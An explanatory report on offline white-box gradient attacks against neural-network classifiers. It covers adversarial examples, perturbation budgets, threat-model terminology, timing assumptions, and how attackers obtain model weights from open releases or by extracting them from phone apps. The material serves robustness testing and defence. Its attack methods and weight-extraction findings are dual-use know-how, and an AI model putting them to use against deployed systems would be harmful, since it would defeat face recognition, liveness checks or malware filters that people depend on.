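# Offline white-box gradient attacks on deep neural networks

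## Background: adversarial examples and the input gradient

An offline white-box gradient attack is a method for making a neural network give a wrong answer. The attacker has a copy of the network, calculates which small changes to an input would raise the network's error fastest, and makes those changes. "White-box" means that the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). "Offline" means that the calculation runs on the attacker's own machine, where nobody limits the time or the number of attempts. The result is usually an adversarial example, such as a photograph that looks unchanged to a person but that the network mislabels.

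Researchers run these attacks mainly as tests, and they tend to regard the white-box attacker as the strongest one. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to attackers who cannot see inside the model, but not the reverse. This is hard to dispute for the best possible attack. Actual attacks, however, are search programs, which can fail to find adversarial examples that exist.

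### From pixels to a label

Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A computer stores an image as a list of $d$ numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. A classifier is a function that takes those numbers and returns $C$ scores, one per class. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a public ranking of classifiers by how well they withstand attack, writes this function as $f:\mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}^C$. The predicted label is the class with the highest score.

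The raw scores that leave the network's last linear layer are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier is given a photograph of a cat and outputs logits of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "dog" and −2.0 for "ship". Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 72%, 27% and 1%, so the classifier labels the photograph "cat".

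The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network did on an input whose true label $y$ is known. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives the true class. The loss is near zero when $p_y$ is near one and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero. For the cat photograph, it is 0.33. If someone altered the photograph so that the "cat" logit fell to 1.2 and the "dog" logit rose to 1.6, the probabilities would become 39%, 59% and 2%, the loss would rise to 0.93, and the predicted label would be "dog".

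The predicted label has no useful gradient, because it stays constant as the pixels change and then jumps. The loss changes gradually, so attackers try to change the label by increasing the loss, though a higher loss does not always produce a wrong label. With three classes, a loss below ln 2 (0.69) guarantees the right label and a loss above ln 3 (1.10) guarantees a wrong one, but between those values either is possible.

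### Two gradients from one calculation

A gradient is a list of derivatives, one for each number that someone might adjust. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that number rose slightly. Training and attacking both use gradients of the same loss, and differ in which numbers they adjust. Lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, set the two problems next to each other. Training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the loss small on given data:

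$$\min_{\theta} \; \text{loss}(\theta, x, y)$$

An attacker holds the weights fixed and looks for a change $\delta$ to the input that makes the loss large, within some set $\Delta$ of allowed changes:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \text{loss}(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

The first problem requires the gradient with respect to the weights, and the second requires the gradient with respect to the input, called the input gradient. Backpropagation computes both. The forward pass runs the input through the network and stores every intermediate value. The backward pass works back from the loss through the layers, using the chain rule to multiply the derivative of each step by the derivatives of the steps after it.

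A small network shows how little separates the two gradients. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, work out the input gradient for a network with one hidden layer and a single output score $g$ between 0 and 1. Let $v_{ki}$ be the weight from input $x_i$ to hidden unit $k$, let $a_k$ be the output of that unit after an S-shaped (sigmoid) function, and let $w_k$ be the weight from the unit to the final score, which passes through a sigmoid too. Then

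$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} = g(1-g)\sum_{k} w_k\, a_k(1-a_k)\, v_{ki}$$

The training gradient for one first-layer weight is

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial v_{ki}} = g(1-g)\, w_k\, a_k(1-a_k)\, x_i$$

The derivatives with respect to the weight and the input share every factor except the last. For the weight, the last factor is the input value; for the input, it is the weight, and the products are summed over all hidden units because each input feeds every one of them. (A loss on top of $g$ adds one more shared factor at the front of both.) Ordinary training doesn't use the input gradient, but any software that can train a network can compute it with little extra computation, so an attacker needs no special tools beyond the model itself.

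In both formulas, the factor $g(1-g)$ makes the input gradient nearly zero when $g$ is very close to 0 or 1, whether or not a small change to the input would be damaging.

### Adversarial examples, norms and ε

Carlini and colleagues define an adversarial example broadly as an input designed to make a machine-learning system err. Most experiments use a narrower definition. Given a natural input $x$ and a measure of distance, they count $x'$ as adversarial if it lies within a distance ε of $x$ and the network misclassifies it. Many papers also require that the network classify $x$ correctly. Otherwise, an ordinary mistake on an unaltered input would count as a successful attack.

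An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one particular label of the attacker's choosing, such as "benign" for a malicious file. In the example above, the untargeted attacker lowers the probability of "cat" and accepts whatever label replaces it, while an attacker who targets "ship" has to raise a score that starts far below the score for "cat". Lecture slides from the University of Oslo (2021) describe a simple targeted attack that computes the input gradient of the target class's score, changes the image by a small step in that direction, and repeats until the target class has the highest score. The slides recommend using the logit as the score instead of the softmax probability, probably because of the vanishing factor just described, which leaves almost no gradient when the target's probability starts near zero. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild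 Patterns*, a history of the field, call targeted and untargeted attacks "error-specific" and "error-generic", and reserve "targeted" for attacks on a particular set of inputs or a particular user.

The distance is usually a norm of the perturbation $\delta = x' - x$. Two norms dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a limit on it lets the attacker alter every pixel slightly. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs, so under a limit on it, a large change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others. In either case, the limit is called the perturbation budget, ε.

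The most common budget is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the full range. A pixel with red 120, green 64 and blue 200 can have red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72 and blue from 192 to 208 after the attack. A value of 3 can only go as low as 0, because the result must still be a valid image.

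RobustBench uses this budget for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and half of it (4/255) for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Its ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, or 3,072 values, so an attacker could use that ℓ2 budget to change every value by 2.3 levels or a single value by 127. Scores under the two norms measure robustness to different sets of changes, so a budget can't be interpreted without its norm.

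Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute the effect of such small changes to the number of inputs. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ values, with weights of average magnitude $m$. An attacker who moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score shifts it by $\epsilon m n$. For a CIFAR-10 image with $\epsilon = 8/255$, the shift is about 96 times the size of a typical weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and if all the weights are equally large, the typical shift is only about 1.7 times the size of a weight. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but the arithmetic gives a fair idea of why changes in a chosen direction have so much more effect than random noise.

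The budgets are conventions, and they are disputed. Croce and colleagues use thresholds from earlier work, which researchers chose so that the true label should stay the same. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors flag almost all the images that RobustBench's standard attacks produce at that size. This is a fair criticism of those attacks, but it applies less to attackers who know of a detector and can take it into account. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed detection methods this way.

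A more basic objection to norm budgets is that real attackers need not keep their changes small. Someone who writes malware needs it to still run after the changes, but has no reason to care how much it differs from the original. Carlini and colleagues accept that norm budgets fit real threats poorly, but defend them, arguing that a model that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too. A norm-bounded test is therefore more useful for finding weaknesses in a model than for certifying that it is robust.

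### The discoveries of 2013

Attacks on machine learning are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli trace the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get spam past linear filters. Many people then hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, succeeded on only 0.025% of the examples, and attributed the detector's robustness to its nonlinearity. According to Biggio and Roli, the success rate was low because the attack was too crude to work on anything more complex than a linear classifier.

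Biggio and colleagues replaced it with gradient descent on the classifier's own score, in one of the earliest gradient attacks on neural networks. Their main experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, each described by how often certain keywords occurred in it. Deleting content can break a PDF, so they let the attacker only add keywords. Between 5 and 10 additions got malicious files past a linear classifier almost every time. The neural networks at first seemed much tougher, even though the attackers had full knowledge of the model. This was because the networks' score was nearly flat far from the boundary between the classes, so the descent stopped after a few steps for most files. When the researchers added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones, many more got through.

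Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, came to the same idea from another direction. They wanted to understand what image networks had learned, and looked for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen label $l$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $f$ returns the label directly, and the second condition keeps all $m$ pixel values valid. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the loss for the target label. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, and repeated the search with different weightings until they found a small change that worked. For every network and image they tried, they found changes that were nearly invisible, although they had expected visible alterations to the objects or the background. AlexNet, the best-known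 image network of the time, classified a whole set of ordinary photographs as "ostrich" after an average distortion of 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, or under two levels out of 255.

Their comparison with random noise rules out the explanation that networks are merely fragile. On handwritten digits, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. The paper also introduced the term "adversarial examples". Its method was slow, and Goodfellow and colleagues considered it to require too much computation to run inside a training loop.

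Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, while Biggio and colleagues fixed a maximum distance and looked for the most confident error within it. Biggio and Roli consider finding the smallest change suitable for studying how sensitive a network is, but fixing the distance better for assessing security, since a real attacker has little reason to stop just past the decision boundary. Benchmarks such as RobustBench also fix a maximum distance, but they count any wrong label as a success, however small the margin.

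### Changing the input and leaving the model alone

All of these are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes only the input to a trained model. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) distinguish evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with training. The attacker may insert or alter training examples (data poisoning) or alter the model's weights (model poisoning). In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a response during training and later triggers it with a special pattern in the input.

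This report does not cover poisoning. A white-box evasion attacker reads the weights but does not change them, so the victim's network works exactly as its owner built it. Carlini and colleagues exclude flipped bits in the weights and planted backdoors because no defence against adversarial examples could hold if the attacker were free to replace the model.

### Why defenders attack their own models

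The simplest reason for designers to attack their own models is that someone else may do it first. Spammers and malware authors profit when a filter fails, and Biggio and Roli urge designers to simulate such attacks before deployment instead of waiting to learn from real ones.

The attacks are useful even when there is no real attacker. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, so they would probably not distinguish the system from one that never fails. An attacker who searches for the failure may find it quickly. Carlini and colleagues also give a scientific reason to use the attacks, because networks that match or beat people on ordinary images can do no better than guessing after changes that would not trouble a person. This suggests that networks and people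 reach their decisions differently.

Researchers have worked on defences for more than a decade, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no current defence satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness for the systems now in use, which increasingly take in images and text together.

One adversarial example within the budget proves that the model fails on that input. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the model is robust there, because a better search might succeed and checking every allowed change is infeasible. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no efficient method is known. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask researchers who build a defence to try as hard as they can to break it.

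## Stating what the attacker knows and when the attack is computed

Anyone who tests a classifier against attack has to specify a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge, permitted changes and resources. Carlini and colleagues consider the threat model part of the defence, even in work unrelated to security, because without one a claim of robustness is usually either unfalsifiable or trivially false. If designers say only that their classifier is "robust", a critic can refute them by painting over the whole image, and they can dismiss any subtler attack as one they never meant to cover.

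The perturbation budget ε limits how much the attacker may change the input, and calling an attack targeted or untargeted states the attacker's goal. What the attacker knows and when the attack is computed are harder to state, because researchers use the same few terms for very different attackers.

### White, grey and black boxes

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues sorts attackers into three groups by what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture (the arrangement of the layers) and the hyperparameters (settings the designers choose, such as the learning rate). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may have query access, the ability to submit inputs and receive labels or confidence scores. Grey-box attackers fall in between. They may know the architecture but not the weights, the weights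 but not the training data, or how the system turns a raw file into the numbers that the model takes in. This last kind of knowledge is valuable in cybersecurity, finance and healthcare.

Vassilev and colleagues concede that the white-box assumptions are very strong. They study such attacks mainly to test a system against worst-case adversaries and evaluate possible mitigations. They call black-box attacks the most practical, since the attacker needs only the interface that ordinary users have. A company that wants to know what an outsider could do now has good reason to run a black-box test, but if it wants assurance about attackers it can't foresee, it has to assume that they know more.

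NIST's grey-box group includes both attackers who know only the architecture and attackers who have the weights but have never seen the training data. This is a problem for gradient attacks because only the second kind of attacker can compute the victim's input gradient. They can compute it exactly, because the formula uses the weights, the input and the label but not the training data. Most researchers who study evasion would call the second kind white-box attackers. Carlini and colleagues, for instance, define white-box access as complete knowledge of the model and its parameters. From here on, a white-box attacker is one who knows the architecture, the weights and any defence, whether or not they have the training data.

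NIST's definition does agree with common usage on defences. It covers an attacker who knows about the mitigations in place, so it includes adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs for a particular defence.

On November 9, 2026, Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of a new edition of the taxonomy, open for public comment until December 18. Its abstract is almost the same as the 2025 one and still lists attacker knowledge among the taxonomy's dimensions, but it replaces "AI systems" with "SI systems". In a bulletin, NIST (2026) defines SI as "Super Intelligence" and says the draft focuses on agentic systems, which can take actions such as browsing the web, and includes a new index of attacks on them. The new wording does not change what an attacker needs to compute a gradient. The 2025 edition is the one to cite until NIST issues a final version.

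### Listing what is known and what is secret

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a study that broke or weakened seven published defences, object to the whole vocabulary. They point out that researchers have used "white-box", "grey-box", "black-box" and "no-box" for slightly different threat models, and often the same word for several. Instead of proposing yet another set of definitions, they list the things that an attacker might or might not know:

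- the architecture and the weights
- the training algorithm and the training data
- any randomness at test time (either the actual random values or only their distribution)
- if the weights are secret, whether the attacker may submit queries, and whether the answer is a full set of logits or only the top label

This is a better way to write a threat model, because the author must decide each item separately. It also shows that a gradient attack requires only the architecture and the weights, plus the distribution of the random values if the model uses any. Query access doesn't help compute the gradient, since an attacker who has the model can run it.

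Athalye and colleagues also believe that any compelling threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and submit queries. This is more than NIST's definition of a black-box attacker requires. Carlini and colleagues reach a similar position from Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key is secret.

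They say that anything a defender keeps secret should be easy to replace after a leak, and that an attacker who can query the system should not be able to extract any information about it. Random numbers that the system draws afresh for each input meet both conditions. A single random vector that the system adds to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. The weights of a large model seem to meet neither condition well. Replacing them means training the model again, and NIST's taxonomy includes a class of attacks, model extraction, that use queries to learn about a model's weights or architecture.

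A threat model should state separately what the attacker knows about the defence's randomness, because defenders have relied on it heavily. Xie and colleagues proposed a defence that resizes each image to a random size and pads it at random before classifying it. Their strongest attack used a small fixed collection of these random patterns and left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack over a larger set of patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried one out by averaging the gradient over random draws, which reduced accuracy to 0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (roughly 8/255). They needed to know how the classifier drew its patterns, but not which one it would draw. If a threat model is described as "white-box" with no mention of randomness, the reader can't tell which of these attacks it allows.

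The same case shows why Athalye and colleagues do not limit the attacker's computation. If two defences are equally robust, but finding an adversarial example takes one second for one and ten seconds for the other, they do not consider the second more robust. For the same reason, they consider a cap of a few thousand attack steps artificial. Theirs is one of the few papers to state outright that the attacker has as much time as needed. In other papers, readers have to infer this, often from the word "offline".

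### What "offline" means

"Offline" most commonly means that the attacker has no deadline for computing the perturbation. In *ROOM*, a study of attacks under real-time deadlines, Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues (2022) observe that most attack algorithms assume the perturbation is generated offline, so running time is secondary. They contrast this with an attacker who hears the start of a command to a voice assistant, predicts the rest, and has to produce a perturbation before the speaker finishes.

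*Online Adversarial Attacks* (Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues, 2021) uses "offline" differently, to describe an attacker who sees every input before choosing which ones to attack. The paper's online attacker sits between a car's sensors and its control system, watches $n$ inputs go past, and may attack at most $k$ of them. The attacker must decide about each input as it arrives and can't go back. This resembles the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates one at a time and must accept or reject each on the spot. The paper compares this online attacker with an ideal offline one, who might still have only a moment to compute each perturbation.

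In work on face recognition, the word can refer to ignorance of the defence. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Inactivation Based Adversarial Defense for Face Recognition*, distinguish "offline defense" from "online defense". Let $M$ be the bare recognition model and $M^*$ the same model with its defence switched on. With $\delta$ for the perturbation, the two attackers solve

$$\delta_{\text{off}} = \arg\max_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}_{M}(x+\delta) \qquad\qquad \delta_{\text{on}} = \arg\max_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}_{M^*}(x+\delta)$$

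The offline attacker makes adversarial examples for the undefended model, and researchers then check whether the defence stops those examples. The online attacker knows about the defence and attacks the model and defence together.

Defences can work much less well when the attacker knows about them. In one experiment, Ren and colleagues computed a forehead sticker meant to make 1,000 different people look like one target person. Without a defence, the model made the wrong match 74.4% of the time. MagNet, an earlier defence that tries to remove perturbations from the input, reduced the error to 4.1% when the attacker did not know about it, but only to 34.9% when the attacker did. Ren and colleagues' own defence reduced it to 2.4% and 7.2% respectively. They consider the test against an attacker who knows the defence more important. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers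 who are unaware of the defence, since stopping them is the bare minimum.

"Robust to offline attacks" could mean that a model withstands an attacker with unlimited time, or only that it withstands one who doesn't know about its defence. Both of Ren and colleagues' attackers could compute their attacks offline.

"Offline" can also refer to where the computation happens. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2021) contrasts "online" gradient analysis on the victim's device with changes that an attacker prepares elsewhere, "in an offline fashion".

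As before, "offline" means that the attacker has no deadline and can choose which machine to compute the attack on. The term doesn't specify whether the attacker knows about the defence, which should be stated with the other assumptions about the attacker's knowledge.

### Two time budgets

Guesmi and colleagues give the most precise account of timing, dividing the attacker's computing time at the moment the attacker obtains the input. The online budget, $T_{\text{on}}$, is the time available after that moment, and the offline budget, $T_{\text{off}}$, is the time available before it, when the attacker may have the model and other images but not the input to be altered.

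A universal perturbation, at one extreme of these budgets, is a single pattern that the attacker computes in advance and adds to any input. It has $T_{\text{off}} = \infty$ and $T_{\text{on}} = 0$, and Guesmi and colleagues call it the offline attack. The usual attack in the research literature is at the other extreme. The attacker takes a particular photograph and works on it for as long as necessary, so $T_{\text{off}} = 0$ and $T_{\text{on}} = \infty$, and the attack is fully online.

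Most people use the words the other way around, as do Guesmi and colleagues when they describe ordinary attacks as generated offline. Their scheme is still consistent, because they classify computation by whether the attacker has seen the input, not by whether the attacker faces a deadline. But applying their label "online" to projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack of many small gradient steps, will mislead readers about how that attack works. Under the definition used here, the ordinary attack and the universal perturbation are both offline, because the attacker computes neither under a deadline.

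The budgets also help to explain why researchers expect the ordinary attack to be the stronger of the two. Suppose $L$ is the loss, $\Delta$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over inputs. Then

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(x+\delta,\,y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

On the left, the attacker has to choose one perturbation for all inputs, while on the right the attacker sees each input before choosing a perturbation for it. Suppose a classifier mislabels one photograph only if the attacker brightens it slightly, and another only if the attacker darkens it slightly. No single change of brightness fools the classifier on both, but an attacker who sees each photograph first can brighten one and darken the other.

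If $T_{\text{on}}$ is unlimited, $T_{\text{off}}$ no longer matters, because the attacker can do any of the earlier computation after seeing the input. An unlimited $T_{\text{on}}$ is therefore the most generous timing assumption a tester can make. It is reasonable for an attacker who uploads a photograph or sends a malware file, who has the input from the start and decides when to submit it. It is much less reasonable for an attacker who wants to interfere with a live camera.

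### Knowledge and timing vary independently

An attacker can have full knowledge and no time, or plenty of time and no knowledge. All four combinations of the extremes occur.

| | Offline: no deadline, computed on the attacker's own machine | Online: computed while inputs arrive, with limited time or attempts |
|---|---|---|
| **White-box** | The attacker runs PGD on a copy of the victim's model for as many steps as it takes, then submits the image. | The attacker knows the weights but has to perturb each incoming input before a deadline (Guesmi and colleagues). |
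| **Black-box** | The attacker trains a surrogate model, attacks that model at leisure, and submits the results in the hope that they also fool the victim. | The attacker watches a stream, uses a surrogate to estimate which inputs are easiest to attack, and gets only $k$ attempts (Mladenovic and colleagues). |

If attackers make the best use of what they have, more knowledge within a column never makes them weaker, because they can ignore it, and neither does more time within a row. The attacker in the top left cell is therefore at least as strong as those in the other three.

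The same kind of argument can't be used to rank the top right cell against the bottom left. An attacker with the exact weights and a few milliseconds might do better or worse than one who spends a month attacking a good surrogate. The outcome depends on the model and the deadline, and can be determined only by experiment.

Most papers rank attackers by knowledge alone and leave the offline condition implicit. In the view of Mladenovic and colleagues, the usual white-box and black-box threat models implicitly assume a static setting, with every input available at all times. NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, but not by the time available to compute them. It calls evasion a "deployment-time" attack, but this refers to when the altered input reaches the model. When researchers describe the white-box attacker as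 the strongest, they nearly always mean one who computes the attack offline.

### Queries and local passes

The phrase "iterative querying" causes similar confusion because people use it for both queries and local passes, which differ greatly in cost and risk. A query is one input that the attacker sends to the victim's deployed system. The victim can count queries, charge for them, refuse them or notice a suspicious pattern. A local pass is one forward or backward computation that the attacker runs on their own copy of the model, where the victim cannot see it.

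For a PGD attack of 100 steps, the attacker runs about 100 forward and 100 backward passes locally, then sends the victim one query containing the finished image. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how long the attack took to converge. At 10,000 steps per image, attacking all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take 100 million steps but only 10,000 queries.

Ren and colleagues also report an attack with up to 10,000 steps, but it is a black-box method. It starts from an image that already fools the face-recognition model and gradually makes it look more like the original image. The attacker has no gradient and needs the model's decision to know whether the changed image still fools it, so against a real system the steps would be queries.

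When the attack tried to make an undefended model classify two pictures of the same person as different people, the average distortion (mean squared error) fell from 0.0031 after 1,000 steps to 0.000089 after 10,000. If a service cut users off after 1,000 queries, this attacker would have to accept a distortion about 35 times as large.

Ren and colleagues ran both their black-box and their gradient attacks as laboratory experiments. Whether a computation counts as a query depends on the situation the experiment represents, particularly whose system would have to supply the result. An attack that relies on queries isn't offline in the sense used here, no matter how much time the attacker takes.

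The distinction affects which limits a threat model can reasonably include. A defender can enforce a limit on queries, and Carlini and colleagues list such a limit among the ordinary variants of black-box access. Mladenovic and colleagues also point out that some defences record past inputs, so each additional attempt increases the risk of detection. A limit on local passes is much harder to justify, because the defender cannot enforce it, unless the attacker faces a deadline. In that case, the threat model should state the deadline itself.

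A query also returns less information than a local pass: at most the network's outputs, without the gradient.

### A worked threat model

Athalye and colleagues give an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ distortion of at most 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access. This is specific enough to test and far better than just saying "robust", but it doesn't specify the dataset, when the attack is computed, or how randomness is handled.

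Suppose a company has trained a classifier on CIFAR-10. As a defence, the system randomly shifts each image before classifying it, by up to two pixels horizontally and two vertically. There are 5 × 5 = 25 possible shifts, including no shift, and each is equally likely.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Model under test | One fixed set of weights, together with the random shift |
| Test inputs | All 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with their true labels |
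| Goal | Any wrong label (untargeted) |
| Allowed change | At most 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, applied directly to the pixels before the shift; all values stay between 0 and 1 |
| Known to the attacker | Architecture, weights, training algorithm, training data, the true label of each image, the shifting procedure and its probabilities |
| Secret | Which shift the system will draw for a given submission |
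| Timing | The attacker has each image before starting and faces no deadline ($T_{\text{on}} = \infty$) |
| Local passes | No limit; the tester reports how many the attack used |
| Queries | None while computing the attack, then one submission per image |
| Score | Robust accuracy: the share of correct labels over all images and all 25 shifts |
| Not allowed | Changing the weights, the training data or the software around the model |

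The secret meets the standard that Carlini and colleagues set, because the system replaces it with every submission and past shifts can't be used to predict the next one. But it probably won't protect the model much, because the attacker can run all 25 shifts locally and average the gradients. Each step then takes about 25 times as much computation, which is no obstacle in an offline attack.

The scoring rule needs as much care as the list of what the attacker knows. For some randomised defences, Athalye and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, under which an attack succeeds only if the classifier is wrong ten times out of ten. If the company's classifier mislabels an altered image under 23 of the 25 shifts, the rule in the table counts this as 92% of a failure. The stricter rule would count it as a successful attack only about 43% of the time ($0.92^{10} \approx 0.43$). A defender who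 adopted the stricter rule without saying so would report a higher robust accuracy for the same model and images.

In the table, the attacker has unlimited passes, but a tester can run only a limited number. Reporting that number lets others check whether more passes would lower the score.

Suppose the company claims a robust accuracy of at least 60% under these conditions. Anyone who gets the score below 60% within the conditions in the table has refuted the claim, even if they never computed a gradient. Fooling the classifier by rotating the images or changing a few pixels from black to white does not refute it, because those changes exceed the budget. Carlini and colleagues consider such results useful, since they may show that the defence has limited practical value, but do not count them as breaking the defence.

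## Deciding whether a real attacker could hold the model

The company in the last example gave its attacker the weights. Whether an attacker could realistically have a deployed system's weights depends on how an outsider could get them. The owner may publish them or ship them inside a product, a thief may copy them, or someone may reconstruct them from the system's answers. An attacker with the exact weights can compute the victim's gradient. With an approximate copy, or only the public model that the victim was built from, the attacker has the gradient of a related network, and the resulting attack may not work on the victim.

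### Published weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places these models, which include Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, near the open end of a scale of access. Models that no outsider can use are at the closed end, and models that outsiders can reach only through an interface are in between.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and counted 2.04 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. The number of users may be very different, because automated software tests download the same files repeatedly and a company that serves a model to millions of customers may download it once. About three quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.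 A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per weight, so many attackers could run one on a single graphics card.

Scientists also use open models heavily. In papers that use several model families, open-weight models make up 59.3% of the uses, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026). However, many of these papers compare a long list of models and may rely mainly on a closed one.

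If a product runs a published model unchanged, attackers have its exact weights. But many developers fine-tune a public base model, training it further on their own data, and they may keep the result private. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of privacy attacks, class an attacker who knows only the base model as grey-box. The base may not be hard to guess, since Lambert and Brand found that 69% of new public fine-tunes and adaptations in February 2026 started from Alibaba's Qwen family. But the Qwen3 series alone has 66 models, so knowing the family doesn't identify the base, and private products may not follow the public pattern.

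An attacker can sometimes succeed knowing only which public model the target was built from. *Smart App Attack* (2022) identified the public model that an Android app's own model came from, built a closely related model and attacked that. This succeeded against 38 of 53 apps, according to *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI that runs on phones. The researchers could examine the apps to identify the public model, so an attacker who had to guess it would probably succeed less often.

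A public base model can also help an attacker recover private weights. Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe an attack on a scheme that scrambled a language model's weights before sending them to unprotected hardware. The attackers matched the directions of the scrambled weights to those of the public weights, and used the matches to recover the private weights.

### Models inside apps and devices

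An app that runs a neural network without an internet connection has to store the network on the phone, where the phone's owner can look for it. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that contained models. Of these, 602 (41%) left the models unencrypted. On Google Play, the share was 74%.

Encryption often failed to protect the rest, because an app has to decrypt its model to run it. Sun and colleagues ran apps with encrypted models and report that they extracted models from 66% of the apps, using methods they call unsophisticated. They recovered 18 different models, which were used in 347 apps because many developers license the same models from a few suppliers. One model, used in 81 apps, performed liveness detection, which checks that a living person is in front of the camera and not a photograph.

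Models on phones are also among the more tempting targets. Sun and colleagues found no security-critical uses among 1,341 apps that sent data to remote models run by Google, Amazon or Baidu. Developers seem to put face recognition and liveness detection on the phone itself, where responses are faster.

More recent studies suggest that models in apps are still easy to get. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) watermarked the models of 327 out of 403 Google Play apps, which required extracting the weights and rewriting some of them. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, gives a similar rate from another study, which reused models from 1,250 of 1,511 leading apps. Encryption may have become more of an obstacle, however. When Huang, Zhang and colleagues tried Sun and colleagues' method on several apps with encrypted models, it failed for nearly half of the models. Some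 of the extracted files lacked the description of how to prepare an input, which an attacker needs as well as the weights.

According to *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023), outsiders could recover the structure of models in Apple's Core ML format but not their weights. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) studied the models that Apple ships in its operating systems and found readable weights in 368 of 1,137 files. They also converted 155 compiled models into a form that standard tools can run. These counts include copies of the same model for different devices, and the two studies examined different software, so they don't measure a trend. Still, a tester can no longer assume that a model's weights are secret just because it is in Core ML format.

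An attacker who extracts a model from a phone app usually gets the exact weights, but needs to do some engineering to compute gradients, because phone software normally runs only the forward pass and leaves out the code for the backward pass. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024) tested 244 models from Google Play apps and found that existing conversion tools could not turn them back into differentiable models. It introduced a new converter, and attacks on the converted models worked about as well as ordinary white-box attacks.

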